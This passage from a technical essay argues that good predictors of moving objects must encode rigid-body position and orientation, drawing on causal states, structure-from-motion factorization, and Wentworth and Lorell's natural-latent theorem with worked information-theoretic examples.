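The proof assumes that we already know which variables matter. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove a version for processes in time that doesn't need this assumption. They put two histories in the same class if both give the same probabilities for futures of every length, and they call these classes causal states.

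Suppose a bead sits at one of eight places around a ring and moves one place at each time step. With probability 0.9 it continues in the direction of its last move, and with probability 0.1 it turns back. An observer records only its positions. The best forecast depends only on the present position and the direction of the last move. The bead therefore has 16 causal states, one for each combination of position and direction.

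| What the predictor keeps | Memory | Uncertainty about the next position |
|---|---|---|
| Present position | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Causal state (position and last direction) | 4 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Last three positions | 4.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

Both columns give entropies. An entropy in bits is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the answer.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no predictor can do better than one that keeps the causal state, and that any predictor that does equally well must divide histories at least as finely, apart from histories with zero probability. If one of its internal states mixed histories from two causal states, the forecast from that state would be an average of two different forecasts, which is more uncertain than the separate forecasts. In the bead example, the last three positions define 32 internal states, and each lies inside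 one of the 16 causal states.

The predictor that uses the causal states needs the least memory of any optimal predictor. Any other predictor with the same accuracy and memory has the same states under different names. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* calls any other optimal predictor "a disguised version of the causal states".

An observer who has seen the bead only once does not yet know its direction. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies causal states to rows of magnetic spins, treats passing through such temporary states as the effort a predictor needs to synchronize with the process. The bead's observer needs only one more tick to learn its direction.

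For a film of a thrown stone, the definition includes velocity as well as position and orientation, because two films can end with the same frame and then continue differently.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, describe how an observer could start with the variables it can measure and wants to predict, then add others until they can be used to predict their own future values. For an irregular stone falling through still air, an observer who started with the position of the stone's centre of mass would add velocity, then orientation, and finally spin, which completes the rigid-body state. In a vacuum, position and velocity would be enough.

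Shalizi and Moore conclude that such large-scale states are partly subjective because the observer chooses the starting variables, but also partly objective because the dynamics determine which others to add. They show that each starting set has only one coarsest closed description.

### How many bits a forecast needs

No real predictor makes perfect forecasts, so the argument must allow for error. Suppose a predictor's forecasts of a coordinate are always within half a millimetre of the truth. If two states of the body lead to values more than a millimetre apart, no single forecast can be that close to both, so the predictor must have different internal states for them. A coordinate that ranges over 1 metre therefore requires about 1,000 internal states, or about 10 bits. At that rate, the twelve numbers of the rigid-body state take about 120 bits.

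A more careful count of the bits depends on how far ahead the predictor must forecast. The table gives this count for a stone whose surface reaches 5 centimetres from its centre, with forecasts up to one second ahead.

| Part of the state | Range | Step | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 m along each axis | 1 mm | 30 |
| Orientation | All orientations | 0.02 radians | 23 |
| Velocity | Up to 10 m/s either way along each axis | 1 mm/s | 43 |
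| Spin | Up to 10 turns a second either way about each axis | 0.02 radians per second | 38 |

The total is 134 bits. A turn of 0.02 radians, just over one degree, moves the farthest points of the stone by a millimetre, and a velocity error of 1 millimetre per second puts the stone a millimetre off after one second. Predicting two seconds ahead with the same accuracy requires twice the precision in velocity and spin, which adds about six bits.

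Specifying a stone's microstate takes far more bits than specifying its position and orientation. The measured entropy of quartz at room temperature is about 2.4 bits per atom, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ bits for a stone of 10²⁵ atoms.

### Questions that need more variables

Premise 1 fails for some questions because their answers depend on details that the rigid-body state leaves out. The sound of a struck stone depends on its vibrations, the load on a table leg depends on a few micrometres of wood, and the moment a glass shelf breaks depends on the length of a crack.

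A predictor that answers such questions needs additional variables, but it still needs the pose if it also forecasts motion. Predicting both how a bell will swing and how it will sound includes predicting how it will swing, so the proof applies to that part of the forecast. In general, asking more questions can only split the causal states into finer ones.

The proof uses premise 1 to rule out the possibility that two objects with different poses have the same future because differences in their finer details exactly offset the difference in pose. This can't happen if the forecast includes the pose an instant from now. A predictor needs the pose even when the outcome can't be predicted with certainty. A phone about to land flat may tip left or right, so the best forecast gives a probability for each, and those probabilities depend on the phone's position and orientation.

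### Questions that need fewer variables

Premise 2 is harder to defend. A kitchen scale predicts very well what an object will weigh tomorrow, yet its internal state contains no information about the object's orientation. The object weighs the same however it is turned, so rigid-body states that differ only in orientation lead to the same forecast.

Many other questions need only part of the state:

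- To say where and when a stone will land on level ground in a vacuum, a predictor needs only three numbers, two for the place and one for the time. A stone at rest 4.9 metres above a spot lands there after one second. So does a stone at the same height that starts 3 metres to the west and moves east at 3 metres per second. The predictor can give both the same internal state.
- A cube with blank, identical faces looks the same in 24 different orientations. A predictor of its appearance can treat them as one, which saves about 4.6 bits.
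- The tumbling of a stone in a vacuum depends on the ratios of its three moments of inertia but not on their sizes, because multiplying all three by the same factor leaves the equation I dω/dt + ω × (I ω) = 0 unchanged. A predictor that only ever watches free flight needs two of the ten inertial parameters and can't learn the mass.

Shalizi and Crutchfield state a similar limit on their theorem. It covers only the hardest task, which is predicting futures of all lengths. A predictor that forecasts only the next minute can treat two histories as the same if they give the same forecast for that minute, even if their forecasts differ afterwards.

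The reply is that a predictor can do without the pose only if it has to predict just a few narrow things. Predicting a camera's image a tenth of a second ahead requires the whole pose, unless the object is symmetrical, and predicting the images at several later moments requires the velocities too. An animal or robot that catches, grips or dodges things needs predictions like these, so premise 2 is plausible for it. But physics alone does not guarantee the premise, which would then be true because of what the predictor has to do.

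### Limited and biased predictors

No animal or machine meets premise 3 exactly. Suppose a predictor has only 50 bits for the stone instead of 134. If it cuts 7 bits from each of the twelve numbers, it can locate the stone only in steps of about 13 centimetres. If it drops orientation and spin, it saves 61 bits and has to cut only about 4 bits from each of the other six numbers, so it can locate the centre of mass in steps of about 14 millimetres. The second choice is better for many purposes, and nobody could recover the stone's orientation from a predictor that makes it.

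In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines two people betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each forecast. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets. Jones can therefore succeed without adopting Brown's more detailed model. Someone who treats every thrown object as a point and ignores the air likewise accepts more errors in exchange for easier forecasts.

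The conclusion is weaker for limited predictors, by an amount given in the approximate version. A predictor must distinguish at least as many states as its required accuracy demands. If it cannot distinguish two orientations, it must make errors whenever the difference between them affects the outcome being predicted.

Bias is less of a problem than limited memory. A predictor that always puts the stone 10 centimetres too far to the left violates premise 3, but its internal state still determines the stone's position, because the predictor makes different forecasts for different positions. Optimal accuracy guarantees this difference, but the proof works without it as long as the forecasts differ.

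### Different ways of storing the same state

A stronger reading of the conclusion is that every good predictor contains a position and an orientation as such. The proof does not support this. A predictor could store the positions p₁, p₂ and p₃ of three paint marks on the stone that do not lie on one line. An outsider can find the orientation from them by computing

e₁ = (p₂ − p₁) / |p₂ − p₁|

e₃ = e₁ × (p₃ − p₁), divided by its own length

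e₂ = e₃ × e₁

These arrows are at right angles to one another and turn with the stone. The centre of mass is p₁ plus a fixed multiple of each arrow. A predictor could also replace the velocities with the marks' positions a hundredth of a second ago.

Some codings are much harder to read. A program could encrypt the 134 bits with a secret key and decrypt them only while it computes a forecast. It would make the same predictions and use the same amount of memory between forecasts as a program that stored the bits unencrypted, so the two are equivalent under the uniqueness theorem. The pose is recoverable in principle, but without the key the memory would look like random digits.

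This limits what the theorem contributes to Quine's problem of models that make identical predictions with different internal structures. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, links his patterns to causal states. The review originally noted that nobody had proved the minimal model unique, and a later addendum reports the proof without saying what it implies for Quine or Dennett. The theorem excludes rivals that need equally little memory but keep different information. Quine's problem remains for rivals that keep the same information in another form, which the theorem allows.

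A predictor that tracked every atom would have no variable for the object's position or orientation. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on next, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is off. Someone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the grid perfectly. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, reappear one cell further along a diagonal every four ticks. Someone who tracks gliders instead can predict a large pattern, but only "sketchily and riskily", as Dennett puts it, because stray cells may break a glider.

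On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the cell-by-cell description takes a million bits. A single glider on an otherwise empty grid takes about 24, with 20 for its position and 4 for its shape and direction. The cell-by-cell predictor has no separate record of the glider, but anyone could work out the glider's position from the cells the predictor stores. Similarly, the stone's pose can be computed from a complete list of atoms, even though the list doesn't store it separately. Forecasts made from the list still depend on the pose, at least in the sense that moving every atom in the list one centimetre to the right would move the forecast too.

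Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing every element, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this standard, the stone's pose is real even if a particular predictor never computes it.

Nobody could build an atom-by-atom predictor in practice, because a memory that stored one bit in each atom would need more than twice as many atoms as the stone it described. Any predictor that follows several objects at once must therefore discard nearly all the detail, though at the accuracy in the table it can't use much less than 134 bits. Limited memory explains why a predictor would ignore individual atoms, but not why it would use angles rather than the positions of three marks.

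### Sorting points into objects

The proof treats everything in view as one system. For two stones, it shows that the predictor's internal state determines all 24 numbers, but a predictor can meet this condition by storing the stones' midpoint and separation instead of each stone's position. The proof therefore does not show that a predictor must divide the world into objects, although the observations often contain enough information to do so.

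This is easiest to see with a simplified camera that ignores perspective, which is a good approximation when an object is far away compared with its depth. Let a point on a rigid body have fixed coordinates a, b and c along the body's own axes. Its position in frame f of a film is

(u_f, v_f) = a i_f + b j_f + c k_f + t_f

where i_f, j_f and k_f are the images of unit arrows along the body's three axes and t_f is the image of its origin. Writing out the point's image positions in all the frames gives one long list of numbers, called its track. Every track on the body is then a combination of the same four lists, with weights a, b, c and 1. The number of lists needed to build all the tracks is their rank, so the rank for one rigid body is at most 4, however many points the camera follows.

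In *Shape and Motion from Image Streams under Orthography* (1992), Tomasi and Kanade measured image positions relative to the average position of the points in each frame, which removes t_f and lowers the rank to 3. In one experiment, they moved a camera around a plastic model of a building and followed 388 points through 150 frames, which gave 116,400 image coordinates. A rank-3 description needs 2,064 numbers, plus 300 for the averages. From this description, they recovered the camera's rotation with an error below 0.4 degrees in every frame.

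The rank alone did not determine the rotation. Mixing the three lists with any invertible 3 × 3 matrix reproduces the same film if the points' coordinates change to match. Requiring the camera's two image axes to have unit length and stay at right angles in every frame made the solution unique, except for the choice of reference axes. Here too, the data determined the information but only partly determined the coordinates used to express it.

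For two bodies, the rank depends on how they are connected. *Recovering Articulated Non-rigid Shapes, Motions and Kinematic Chains from Video*, a thesis that builds on work by Yan and Pollefeys, derives the values from the tracks that the bodies share. Two separate bodies need four lists each, so the rank is 8. With a ball joint, both bodies contain the joint's centre, so they share one list and the rank is 7. With a hinge, both contain every point on the axis, so they share two lists and the rank is 6.

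| Connection between two parts | Degrees of freedom | Greatest rank of the tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Weld | 6 | 4 |
| Hinge | 7 | 6 |
| Ball joint | 9 | 7 |
| None | 12 | 8 |

In *Articulated Structure From Motion by Factorization*, Tresadern and Reid (2005) found these differences in real films. They used singular values, which measure how much each independent component contributes to the tracks. Noise keeps the values for the extra components from being exactly zero, so they looked for a sharp drop. For two bodies moving independently, the sixth, seventh and eighth values were 4.9, 4.4 and 3.0 thousandths of the total. With a ball joint, the eighth was 0.7 thousandths, and with a hinge, the seventh and eighth were 0.4 and 0.3.

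A program can use the same structure to sort points into objects without knowing their shapes or how many there are. The thesis describes a method that João Costeira and Takeo Kanade published in 1998. The method reduces each point's track to a short list of numbers and multiplies the lists in pairs. For two points on independently moving bodies, the product is zero. Reordering the points so that the nonzero products form blocks gives one block for each object.

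This method fails for linked parts because their tracks overlap and the products are no longer zero. Yan and Pollefeys instead fit a small set of lists to each track and its closest neighbours, then compare these sets. In an earlier test on a film of a toy truck with a moving shovel, an existing algorithm sorted the tracks into two groups, and the lists that both groups shared gave the position of the shovel's axis.

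Other scenes are harder to divide. A flat object has a rank of 3 and a straight one 2, and objects that hardly turn can have a lower rank too. If any number of objects move in straight lines at constant speed without turning, their total rank, measured from the average of the points, is at most 6, because each point's track depends only on its starting position and velocity, which are three numbers each. A hundred cars on straight roads therefore have a rank no higher than that of two parts joined by a hinge, although the cars' different speeds may still distinguish them. Flexible bodies raise the rank. One example in the thesis is a human figure with nine rigid parts and a face that moves between three basic shapes. The ranks of the parts add up to 46, and the joints reduce the total to 31.

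A predictor can learn to treat objects as separate when it has seen them move independently. Two books on a tray, for example, move as a single rigid body until someone tilts the tray. A predictor that only ever sees them move together can treat them as one object without losing accuracy, but it must allow for them separating if it also has to predict what happens when the tray tilts.

Even when a scene can be divided into objects, a predictor does not have to store them separately. The best reason to do so is that it leaves less to learn. Five stones that do not touch each follow the same law in 12 variables, so a predictor that keeps them separate can learn that law once and reuse it, while one that mixes their coordinates has to learn a single law in 60 variables. This makes separate records likely in a predictor that has to learn from limited experience, but it does not prove that every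 predictor will have them.

### Two clusters of particles

Storing objects separately helps most if each affects the others only through a short summary. In *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, Wentworth (2023) checked whether this holds for two clusters of particles that attract each other by gravity. He scattered each cluster's particles at random in a cube with sides of length 1, and shifted one cube by 2 units along each axis. He describes about 1,000 particles per cluster, but his code uses 500 and 450.

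The first cluster produces a gravitational potential at each position y in the second:

φ(y) = −Σᵢ 1/|y − xᵢ|

where the xᵢ are the positions of the first cluster's particles. If a summary of k numbers carried the first cluster's entire influence, every small change in its 1,500 coordinates would affect the second cluster only through those k numbers. Wentworth therefore computed how each of the 450 potentials responds to each of the 1,500 coordinates and counted the singular values of the resulting table that were not close to zero.

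The values fell in steps. A few components gave a relative precision of about e⁻², or 14 per cent, and each further step required a larger group of components. After about 120 components, the remaining values were no larger than the computer's rounding errors. The standard expansion of a gravitational field probably explains this pattern. Its first correction to the total mass takes three numbers, which give the centre of mass. The next correction takes five, the one after that takes seven, and so on, so the first ten take 120 numbers in total.

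The test supports the idea that separated chunks of matter interact through far fewer variables than they contain, but it covers only one moment and one kind of force. Wentworth warns that the method would not work for discrete variables. He also warns that derivatives usually grow without limit in chaotic systems, which he thinks give rise to many useful summaries, including those of a gas. He chose the two clusters himself, so the test does not show that a predictor would find the division on its own.

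For loose particles, the number of variables needed falls as the distance between the clusters grows and rises with the precision required of the forecast. If the 500 particles of the first cluster instead formed a rigid body of known shape, the six coordinates of its position and orientation would determine the potential exactly at any distance.

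## The argument from redundancy among the parts

While the argument from prediction follows one predictor through time, the argument from redundancy compares two. It relies on the fact that many separate pieces of a stone carry the same information about where the stone is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that when the parts of a system share information in this way, predictors must have that information in common even if their internal variables are very different. Whether a real stone meets the theorem's conditions depends on how finely the predictors measure it and how they divide it into parts.

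### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the positions of the atoms in two patches of a stone. Each of them explains the observations with a latent variable, which is a quantity they infer instead of observing it directly. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

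redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that, given Λ, one patch carries no further information about the other. Redundancy means that we can compute Λ from either patch alone. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. We can determine it from any sizeable sample, and once we know it, examining the molecules in one sample lets us learn almost nothing about those in a distant one.

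Real systems meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error ε_med is the information that the patches still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error ε_red is the entropy that remains in Λ after someone has seen only one patch. If Bob's variable Λ_B satisfies mediation and Alice's variable Λ_A satisfies redundancy, each to within its error, then

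H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where the left side is the entropy that remains in Alice's variable for someone who knows Bob's.

In the exact case, the two patches are independent given Λ_B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Λ_B therefore determines Λ_A.

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a similarly short proof of the approximate version. The entropy of Λ_A given Λ_B is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy that remains once X₁ is also known, which is at most ε_red. The second is the information that Λ_A and X₁ share given Λ_B. This is at most the information that X₂ and X₁ share given Λ_B, ε_med, plus the uncertainty about Λ_A that remains once X₂ is known, which is again at most ε_red.

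If both variables are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can be sure of computing her variable from Bob's only if she could compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Bob could use X₁ as his variable, since it accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice would then have to compute hers from X₁. The same reasoning applies to X₂.

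The theorem shows only that the shared information is recoverable, since the inequality would still hold if Bob encrypted his variable. But it covers a wide range of predictors. If a predictor observes X₁ and then makes the best possible forecast of X₂, its memory is a sufficient statistic and therefore mediates between X₁ and X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell checked a version of the inequality on real data in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024). They ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, to assign about 150 iris flowers to clusters based on four measurements of each flower. The theory gave upper limits of 0.366 and 0.444 bits for the uncertainty about a flower's label in one run given its label in the other. The measured uncertainty was 0.222 bits in both directions, compared with about 1.57 bits in each label. The two runs also made slightly different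 predictions about new flowers, which the theory does not allow, and Wentworth and Lorell had no way to include this difference in the error.

### How precisely the atoms fix a position

Suppose that we know a stone's shape and orientation, and that each of its n atoms strays from its proper place by an independent random amount with standard deviation s in some direction. Each atom then gives the stone's position in that direction with an error of s, and together they give it with an error of s/√n. Without one of the atoms the error would be s/√(n − 1), which raises the entropy of the estimate by

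½ log₂(n/(n − 1)) ≈ 0.72/n bits

With 10²⁰ atoms, ignoring one of them costs less than 10⁻²⁰ bits.

Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses this insensitivity to define redundant information. The procedure discards the value of one variable, draws a new value from the probabilities that the others imply, and repeats this many times with different variables. The information that remains is redundant. In his example, n people measure a stick, each with an error of s. Redrawing the length and then all the measurements shifts their average by about s/√n, so after t rounds it has drifted by about s√(t/n). With 10²⁰ measurements, the average takes around 10²⁰ rounds to drift by the error of a single one. With any finite number of variables it eventually drifts away, so Wentworth's exact results require infinitely many. He admits that he handles the limits loosely.

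The exact average of the atoms' positions is not a natural latent. Anyone who knows the average and all but one of the positions can calculate the last one exactly, so the positions are not independent given the average. Wentworth and Lorell make this point about the rolls of a die and replace the exact average with an estimate that has a small random error.

Their 2025 theorem uses the stricter form of redundancy, in which each part alone determines the variable. No patch of a stone determines its position to every decimal place, so we have to round. *$500 Bounty Problem* illustrates this with a coin whose label gives its exact bias, tossed in two batches of 200. Neither batch reveals the whole label, but either one usually reveals its first binary digit, which indicates whether the bias is above or below one half. If an estimate has a normally distributed error δ and we round to steps of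 width w, with w much larger than δ, the uncertainty about the rounded value is on average about

2.6 δ/w bits

because the estimate leaves doubt only near the boundary between two steps. For the coin, if every bias is equally likely, this gives 0.09 bits.

Suppose that instruments locate each of two patches of a stone with an independent error of 1 nanometre, and that Alice rounds the stone's position to steps of 10 nanometres. Her redundancy error is 0.26 bits. If Bob uses the exact position, which mediates perfectly, the theorem limits the uncertainty about her value given his to 0.52 bits. If Bob also rounds to 10 nanometres, but with steps offset from hers by 5 nanometres, his mediation error is about 1.1 bits, because both patches show roughly where within his step the stone lies. This raises the limit to about 1.6 bits. The true uncertainty is 1 bit, since each of Bob's steps is split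 equally between two of Alice's. Specifying a position within one metre takes about 27 bits at this resolution, so Alice and Bob agree on nearly all of the information.

Coarser rounding, in steps of 100 nanometres, lowers the redundancy error to 0.03 bits but raises the mediation error to about 4.1 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell first worked with latents that included some random error. They switched to latents that the observations determine because these give a cleaner guarantee. They support the switch with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which claims that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, one determined by the observations does too. A step in the first proof was invalid, and they published a new proof in August 2026.

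The number of parts also matters, because the errors in the general theorem add up over all of them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many small parts into a few large ones, such as two batches of 500 die rolls instead of 1,000 single rolls. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* notes that two or three parts that each determine the variable are enough to establish that two agents' latents match, so two patches of a stone suffice.

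### The teacup

Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 post applies these ideas to a rigid teacup. The post is about how two people can mean the same thing by a word. A child can learn a word from a few examples only if it has few candidate meanings, and natural latents might supply them.

They imagine a simulation that records the position and orientation of every particle in the cup at every moment. For 1,000 particles and 1,000 moments, that is six million numbers. If the cup is rigid, two pieces of information replace them:

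- The trajectory is the path of one reference particle, including its changing orientation, and takes 6,000 numbers.
- The geometry is the position and orientation of every other particle relative to the reference particle, and takes 5,994 numbers.

The cup's trajectory should be a natural latent over its particles. It satisfies redundancy because any one particle's path is enough to infer it. It satisfies mediation because it determines every particle's path, so once it is known, one particle's path adds no information about another's.

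The cup's geometry should be a natural latent over moments in time. It stays the same, so an observer can work it out from the particles' positions at any one moment. If the cup moves about randomly for long enough, the observer also can't learn anything about a much later snapshot from an early one except the geometry. But a cup drifting through empty space keeps its momentum and angular momentum, so early and late snapshots that include velocities would share those as well.

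Wentworth and Lorell then suggest that nouns for rigid objects, such as "teacup", refer to clusters of similar geometries, and that verbs such as "fall" refer to clusters of similar trajectories. They do not specify which features of a geometry or trajectory a person would use to form the clusters.

The model is presented as a sketch with large gaps, and nothing about it is proved. One gap is that the argument for the trajectory assumes that the observer knows the cup's geometry. An observer who sees a particle from the handle can't tell where the rest of the cup is without knowing that the particle belongs to the handle and where the handle is attached. The trajectory is therefore natural only for observers who already know the geometry.

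Real atoms raise a related problem because they lack the kind of orientation the simulation gives its particles. If a cup's shape is known, the position of one atom gives three of the six numbers in the cup's pose, but the cup could still be turned about that atom in any direction. Each part therefore has to be a patch with at least three atoms that are not all on one line, and it has to be large enough to fix the orientation accurately.

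The argument has another gap when there are several objects. The geometry is whatever one snapshot of the scene tells us about every other snapshot, so with two cups on a table it is a single variable describing both shapes. Neither cup's trajectory is redundant over all the particles, because it cannot be inferred from the particles of the other cup.

A possible repair is to compare patches in pairs. Patches of the same moving cup share much information about position, while patches of cups that move independently share none, so comparing pairs would sort the particles into cups. This resembles the method that sorts points on film into objects and has the same weakness, since it would count two cups on a moving tray as one. Wentworth and Lorell leave the problem open.

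### Are distant patches independent?

In the teacup model, mediation holds because a perfectly rigid body has no motion apart from its trajectory. The atoms of a real solid also vibrate, so mediation requires the vibrations of separate patches to be unrelated. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* claims that the vibrations of patches far apart on a gear are statistically independent, given the gear's overall rotation.

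Wentworth pictures the metal between two patches as a series of layers. Each layer interacts directly only with the next, so any information one patch carries about the other must pass through every layer. Some information is lost at each step unless it can be computed exactly from each layer alone. After enough layers, only information of that kind survives, such as the rotation. The argument assumes that only the rotation survives, although temperature does too.

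Wentworth gives no figures for the gear, but we can calculate some for a simpler solid, a free elastic bar of length L, cross-section A and Young's modulus E, considering only its lengthwise motion. If we divide the bar into many thin slices, each slice acts as a spring, and in thermal equilibrium the slices stretch and shrink independently.

If a slice at a fraction p of the way along the bar lengthens by e, the material on either side moves apart. The centre of mass stays where it is, so the left end moves by −(1 − p)e and the right end by +pe. Adding up the slices means averaging over p from 0 to 1. The average of p² is 1/3, as is the average of (1 − p)², and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. The displacements of the two ends, relative to the centre of mass, therefore have variances and a correlation of

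variance of each end = k_BT L / (3EA)

correlation = −(1/6) / (1/3) = −1/2

For normally distributed quantities with correlation c, the shared information is

−½ log₂(1 − c²) = −½ log₂(3/4) ≈ 0.21 bits

Stiffness cancels out of the correlation, which is −1/2 for both a rubber bar and a steel bar, even though the ends of the rubber bar move hundreds of times as far. So if an observer can measure a solid perfectly, making the solid stiffer doesn't bring it any closer to mediation.

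Measurement error has a much larger effect. Each end of the 10-centimetre steel bar from the earlier examples strays from its proper place by about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. If an observer measures each end with an independent error of 1 nanometre, the correlation between the measurements is −3 × 10⁻¹², and they share less than 10⁻²³ bits of information. For any possible observer, the position of the centre of mass mediates between the ends.

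The correlation also depends on which point we use to describe the bar's position. Measured from the middle of the bar, the left end's position depends only on the slices to the left and the right end's only on those to the right, so the two are independent. The middle therefore mediates perfectly in this model, but the position of either end determines the middle's position only to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. At that resolution the centre of mass and the middle are different summaries, though at 1 nanometre they are indistinguishable.

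In a three-dimensional solid, vibrations can travel between two patches by many routes. A wave of wavelength λ stretches the material in proportion to its amplitude divided by λ. Its energy is therefore proportional to the square of that ratio, and since every wave has the same average thermal energy, the square of the amplitude is proportional to λ². Adding up the waves in all directions gives the displacements of two points a distance r apart a covariance of about

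k_BT / (4πGr)

for each direction of motion, where G is the stiffness and we ignore the difference between lengthwise and sideways waves. The average displacement of a ball of material of diameter d has a variance of 12/(5d) times k_BT/(4πG). Dividing the covariance of two such balls by this variance gives

correlation ≈ 0.4 d/r

as long as the whole body is much larger than r. Using the atomic spacing for d gives nearly the same result for single atoms.

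| Parts | Correlation | Shared information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of a bar, measured perfectly | −0.5 | 0.21 |
| Ends of the steel bar, 1 nm measurement error | −3 × 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Balls of material 1 mm wide, 1 cm apart | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Balls of material 1 nm wide, 1 cm apart | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Single iron atoms, 1 cm apart | 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Wentworth's patches contain about a hundred atoms each and are about a nanometre wide, so his claim is very nearly true of them. It is less accurate for larger patches at the same distance, because averaging over more atoms removes their independent jitter but leaves the slow vibrations that both patches take part in. These vibrations also make s/√n an underestimate of the error in a real solid. With an s of 10⁻¹¹ metres, the formula implies that a cubic millimetre of iron is enough to determine the whole object's position to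 within 10⁻²¹ metres, but shared vibrations move such a patch by far more than that.

*Anatomy of a Gear* describes the correlation between atoms as fading over a short distance. This description fits the atoms' velocities better than their positions. The correlation between positions halves each time the distance doubles, with no definite cutoff. In a classical solid in thermal equilibrium, the velocities of different atoms at any one moment are independent, even for neighbours, apart from a minute correlation that comes from fixing the total momentum and angular momentum. The gear's rotation speed is therefore a better mediator between velocities than its rotation angle is between positions.

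### Who chooses the parts and the probabilities

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. A reader of *Abstractions as Redundant Information* objected that this assumption may already contain the answer. If the variables are "pencil 1", "pencil 2" and so on, they unsurprisingly share the general properties of pencils, but something must first have picked out the pencils.

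Dividing a system into different parts can create or remove shared information. Suppose two stones lie along a line at independent positions, one with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the other of 1 centimetre. If each stone is a part, the parts share no information. A predictor could instead use the sum and difference of the positions as the parts. These have a correlation of 0.98 and share 2.3 bits, because both depend mainly on the stone whose position is less certain.

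In the 2024 post, Wentworth writes that he is usually willing to assume that agents agree on which things are near one another in space and time. Each part is then the state of the world at one place and time. How an agent describes a part does not affect the natural latents, so Alice could describe it in metres and Bob in an encrypted code. But neither description can mix together things that are far apart, as the sum of two distant positions does. The assumption suits creatures with eyes and skin, since each sensor receives signals from a small region, but it does not follow from the theorem.

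The assumption also conflicts with part of the teacup model. The simulation follows labelled particles, but Wentworth and Lorell concede that particles are already a choice of description and suggest using fixed regions of space instead. A fixed region inside a uniform grey stone contains only grey, which fits a huge number of poses. To infer the pose from a patch of the stone, an observer must know which patch it is, and after the stone has moved, this requires having tracked the patch. Regions that contain an edge or a mark provide more information about the pose, so redundancy over fixed regions depends on the object's appearance as well as its rigidity.

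*Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs* (2026) takes an approach that needs no agreed parts. It considers two of the shortest possible programs for producing some data D. One first produces an intermediate string S₁ and uses it to produce D, while the other does the same with a different string S₂. If K is the length of the shortest program for a task, then

K(D) ≈ K(S₁) + K(D | S₁) ≈ K(S₂) + K(D | S₂)

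Since a shortest program for D can produce S₁ on the way, including S₁ in the output costs almost nothing extra. The same is true of S₂, so

K(D) ≈ K(S₁, S₂) + K(D | S₁, S₂)

There is therefore a third program of about the same length that produces both strings first and then the data.

Suppose a film of a stone compresses to a million bits. One program first specifies the stone's trajectory in 100,000 bits, and another first specifies its shape in 60,000. If the trajectory and the shape share no information, the two programs can be combined into one that specifies both and needs only 840,000 more bits to produce the film.

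The post calls the result a toy, partly because real programs usually begin by defining tools that all their later parts share. One reader argued that the combined program might produce the data from S₁ alone and find S₂ by a search, without meaningfully using S₂. But if the strings are independent, the last stage is shorter than it would be with either string alone, so it must use both. The result shows that good descriptions can be combined, which is weaker than the natural latent theorem's guarantee that one agent's variable can be computed from the other's.

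Probabilities raise the same kind of problem as parts. The redrawing procedure seems to use somebody's uncertainty, so the reader who raised the pencils worried that the resulting abstractions would depend on the observer. If an observer already knows a statue's exact position, two patches of the statue share no new information about where it is, so the position is no longer a latent for that observer.

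Another reader asked Wentworth why he does not define abstractions as the ingredients of good predictive models. He answered that he first wants to find the abstractions within a single complete model of the world. He expects these to be the only things an agent inside that world could usefully measure, and he would then ask which models fit them. This leaves open whose probabilities the complete model should contain. The question does not arise in the 2025 theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the parts. The theorem therefore applies to two well-informed observers of the same stone, but not to a novice and an expert who disagree about what the stone will do.

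### Scissors and nanomachines

Some objects have a state that can't be determined from any single part. Critics of the redundancy condition give the example of a nanomachine built atom by atom, in which one limb can be in the same position whether the machine is collecting material or travelling. A simpler example is a machine with two limbs, each either up or down, that travels when they match and collects when they don't. If all four combinations are equally likely, knowing the position of one limb gives no information about what the machine is doing, but knowing both positions is enough to tell.

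Scissors are an example of how the theorem applies in such a case. The rivet imposes five equations on the two blades, because its position (three numbers) and the direction of its axis (two numbers) must be the same for both. These five numbers can be determined from either blade alone. If an idealized pair can turn all the way round its rivet, with every opening angle equally likely, then given the five numbers, one blade provides no information about how far the other has turned. The five numbers are therefore a natural latent over the blades. They do not include the opening angle or the full pose of either blade.

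This fits a general rule in Wentworth and Lorell's paper. An exact natural latent exists between two parts only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from either part, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Real scissors fail this condition because they open to only about 90 degrees, so seeing one blade rules out three quarters of the directions the other might point. If all the permitted angles are equally likely, the blades share 2 bits of information beyond the five numbers, and neither blade determines those bits on its own.

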